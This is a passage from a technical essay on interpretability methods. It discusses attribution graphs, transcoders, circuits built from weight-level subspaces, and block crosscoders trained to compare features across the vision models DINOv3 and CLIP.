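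However, the researchers needed the latents to find the geometry. They first tried to understand the behaviour with probes and patching alone, but made little progress. Some of their probes targeted a mixture of the current position and the line width, and they did not expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. They learned from the graph which quantities to look for. They say the geometric description took a lot of researcher time and may be hard to extend to concepts without a known continuous variable. For the more semantic steps, such as choosing "aluminum", they relied entirely on latents. They call their result "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and ask for unsupervised methods that find such structures.

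A shorter graph can also hide real steps. Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from input to output was 3.7 edges long with transcoders that each cover a single layer, and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph reduced to latents in the first layer. However, the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another, and the shorter graph did not. A subspace node could similarly hide a computation among the values inside it.

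Researchers have not yet settled which single units make the best nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built graphs from the model's own MLP neurons and compared them with transcoder graphs on how much of the output each graph traces to the input tokens instead of to error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units, one published family of transcoders did better than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. A test of block transcoders would therefore have to compare them with neurons as well as with ordinary transcoders.

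### Circuits read from the weights

An attribution graph describes one prompt, partly because different latents are active on different prompts. Huang and Hahn propose building circuits from the subspaces that neighbor distance minimization (NDM) finds. These subspaces and the model's weights are the same for every input. One could therefore check which subspaces an attention head's query, key and value matrices read from and which subspace its output goes to, then connect the subspaces of different layers accordingly. The result would resemble a program in which each subspace is a variable.

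The two subspaces for stored knowledge in Qwen2.5-1.5B suggest what such a circuit might look like. Huang and Hahn suspect that MLPs retrieve facts about a person into one of them, and that attention heads then carry the facts to other tokens, into a later-layer subspace similar to the second. They say this hypothesis needs more rigorous experiments. They have not yet traced these connections through the weights, and they propose subspace circuits as future work.

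Connections are hard to read from weights because large subspaces overlap with almost everything. If a head's value matrix were unrelated to the partition, about 17% of its squared weights would still fall in a given 128-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 small, since 128 is a sixth of the model's 768 dimensions. A connection has to clearly exceed this baseline. Even then, the weights show only that information *could* flow, as the head may rarely attend to the relevant token. MLPs are harder still. We can see which subspaces a neuron reads, but to understand how it combines them we also have to consider its non-linearity.

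Ameisen and colleagues encountered a related problem with single latents. For cross-layer latents, the part of the weight w that runs directly through the residual stream does not depend on the prompt. But many of the largest such weights connected latents with no apparent relation, including some that are never active together. The researchers call this interference. To reduce it, they multiplied each weight V_st by a measure of how strongly the two latents are active together:

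V_st E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over many inputs. This made many more of the strongest connections interpretable. It also promoted some extremely small weights and handled inhibition poorly, because a latent that reliably switches another off is seldom active at the same time.

The correction would have little effect on NDM's subspaces, because they always have a value. Particular values within them could still interfere, especially if rare features share a subspace in superposition. The subspaces are also not yet interpretable enough to serve as clear nodes. Huang and Hahn could not interpret four of the 13 subspaces in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, and the meaning of at least one subspace in layer 4 depends on the input. A connection that is valid for all inputs is less useful if it carries information about repetition on one prompt and about the current token on another.

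A reasonable first test would use a variable that keeps its meaning across layers, such as position in the text, which has a 32-dimensional subspace in both layer 4 and layer 9. If the weights connect these two subspaces much more strongly than random subspaces of the same size, and if changing the position in layer 4 changes it correspondingly in layer 9 on many kinds of text, that would demonstrate at least one edge.

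### Blocks shared between models

Comparing two models, or two layers of one model, requires units that appear in both. A crosscoder provides them by giving each latent one value and a separate decoder direction for each model or layer. Jerpelea and Ananthram extended this to blocks. For activations xᴬ and xᴮ of two models on the same input, their block crosscoder computes

z = Πₖ(Eᴬxᴬ + Eᴮxᴮ), xᴬ ≈ Σ D_gᴬ z_g, xᴮ ≈ Σ D_gᴮ z_g

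Eᴬ and Eᴮ are the encoders, and Πₖ keeps the k blocks with the largest norms. So each active block has one position z_g, which the two decoders map to a contribution to each model.

The researchers tested it on synthetic data with 64 features shared by both models, 32 found only in model A and 32 found only in model B. The crosscoder often put a feature of A and an unrelated feature of B into the same block. For example, in a three-dimensional block, a circle from A could use the first two coordinates and a line from B the third. Dᴬ would then not use the third coordinate, and Dᴮ would not use the first two, so the features could vary independently without harming either reconstruction. Combining features this way would do little to reduce an ordinary crosscoder's loss, because a latent has only one value and the two features would have to rise and fall together.

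This fault matters for any graph built on such blocks, since a node that seems to link the two models may contain nothing that they share. To reduce the problem, Jerpelea and Ananthram used a technique from Jiralerspong and Bricken that divides the dictionary into three pools before training. Both models share one pool, and each of the other two pools can write to only one model. This made collisions much rarer, but they can still occur because a block in the shared pool has a decoder for each model and can hold one private feature from each. The researcher also has to guess the pool sizes in advance.

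They then trained a crosscoder of 8,192 blocks on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, with half the blocks shared and a quarter reserved for each model. It explained 71% of the variance in DINOv3 and 66% in CLIP. To check it, they matched its blocks by firing rate with those of dictionaries trained on each model alone:

| Dictionary trained on | Blocks recovered | From shared pool | From DINOv3 pool | From CLIP pool |
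|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 82% | 26% | 73% | 1% |
| CLIP | 53% | 62% | 5% | 33% |

The last three columns divide up the recovered blocks. Most of the recovered DINOv3 blocks are private, while most of the recovered CLIP blocks are shared. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's visual features are largely a subset of DINOv3's or its private features are harder to recover. The low recovery for CLIP is a reason for caution, because the missing 47% may include many of its private features.

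The same researchers also trained linear maps from one layer to another and used blocks to examine what the maps preserve. This is perhaps the closest existing work to matrix-valued edges between learned blocks, but they left the details for a later paper. A crosscoder for several layers of one model could help with attribution graphs by treating a weekday circle that persists through ten layers as one node. It would probably need protection against the same fault, since an early-layer feature and an unrelated late-layer feature could share a block.
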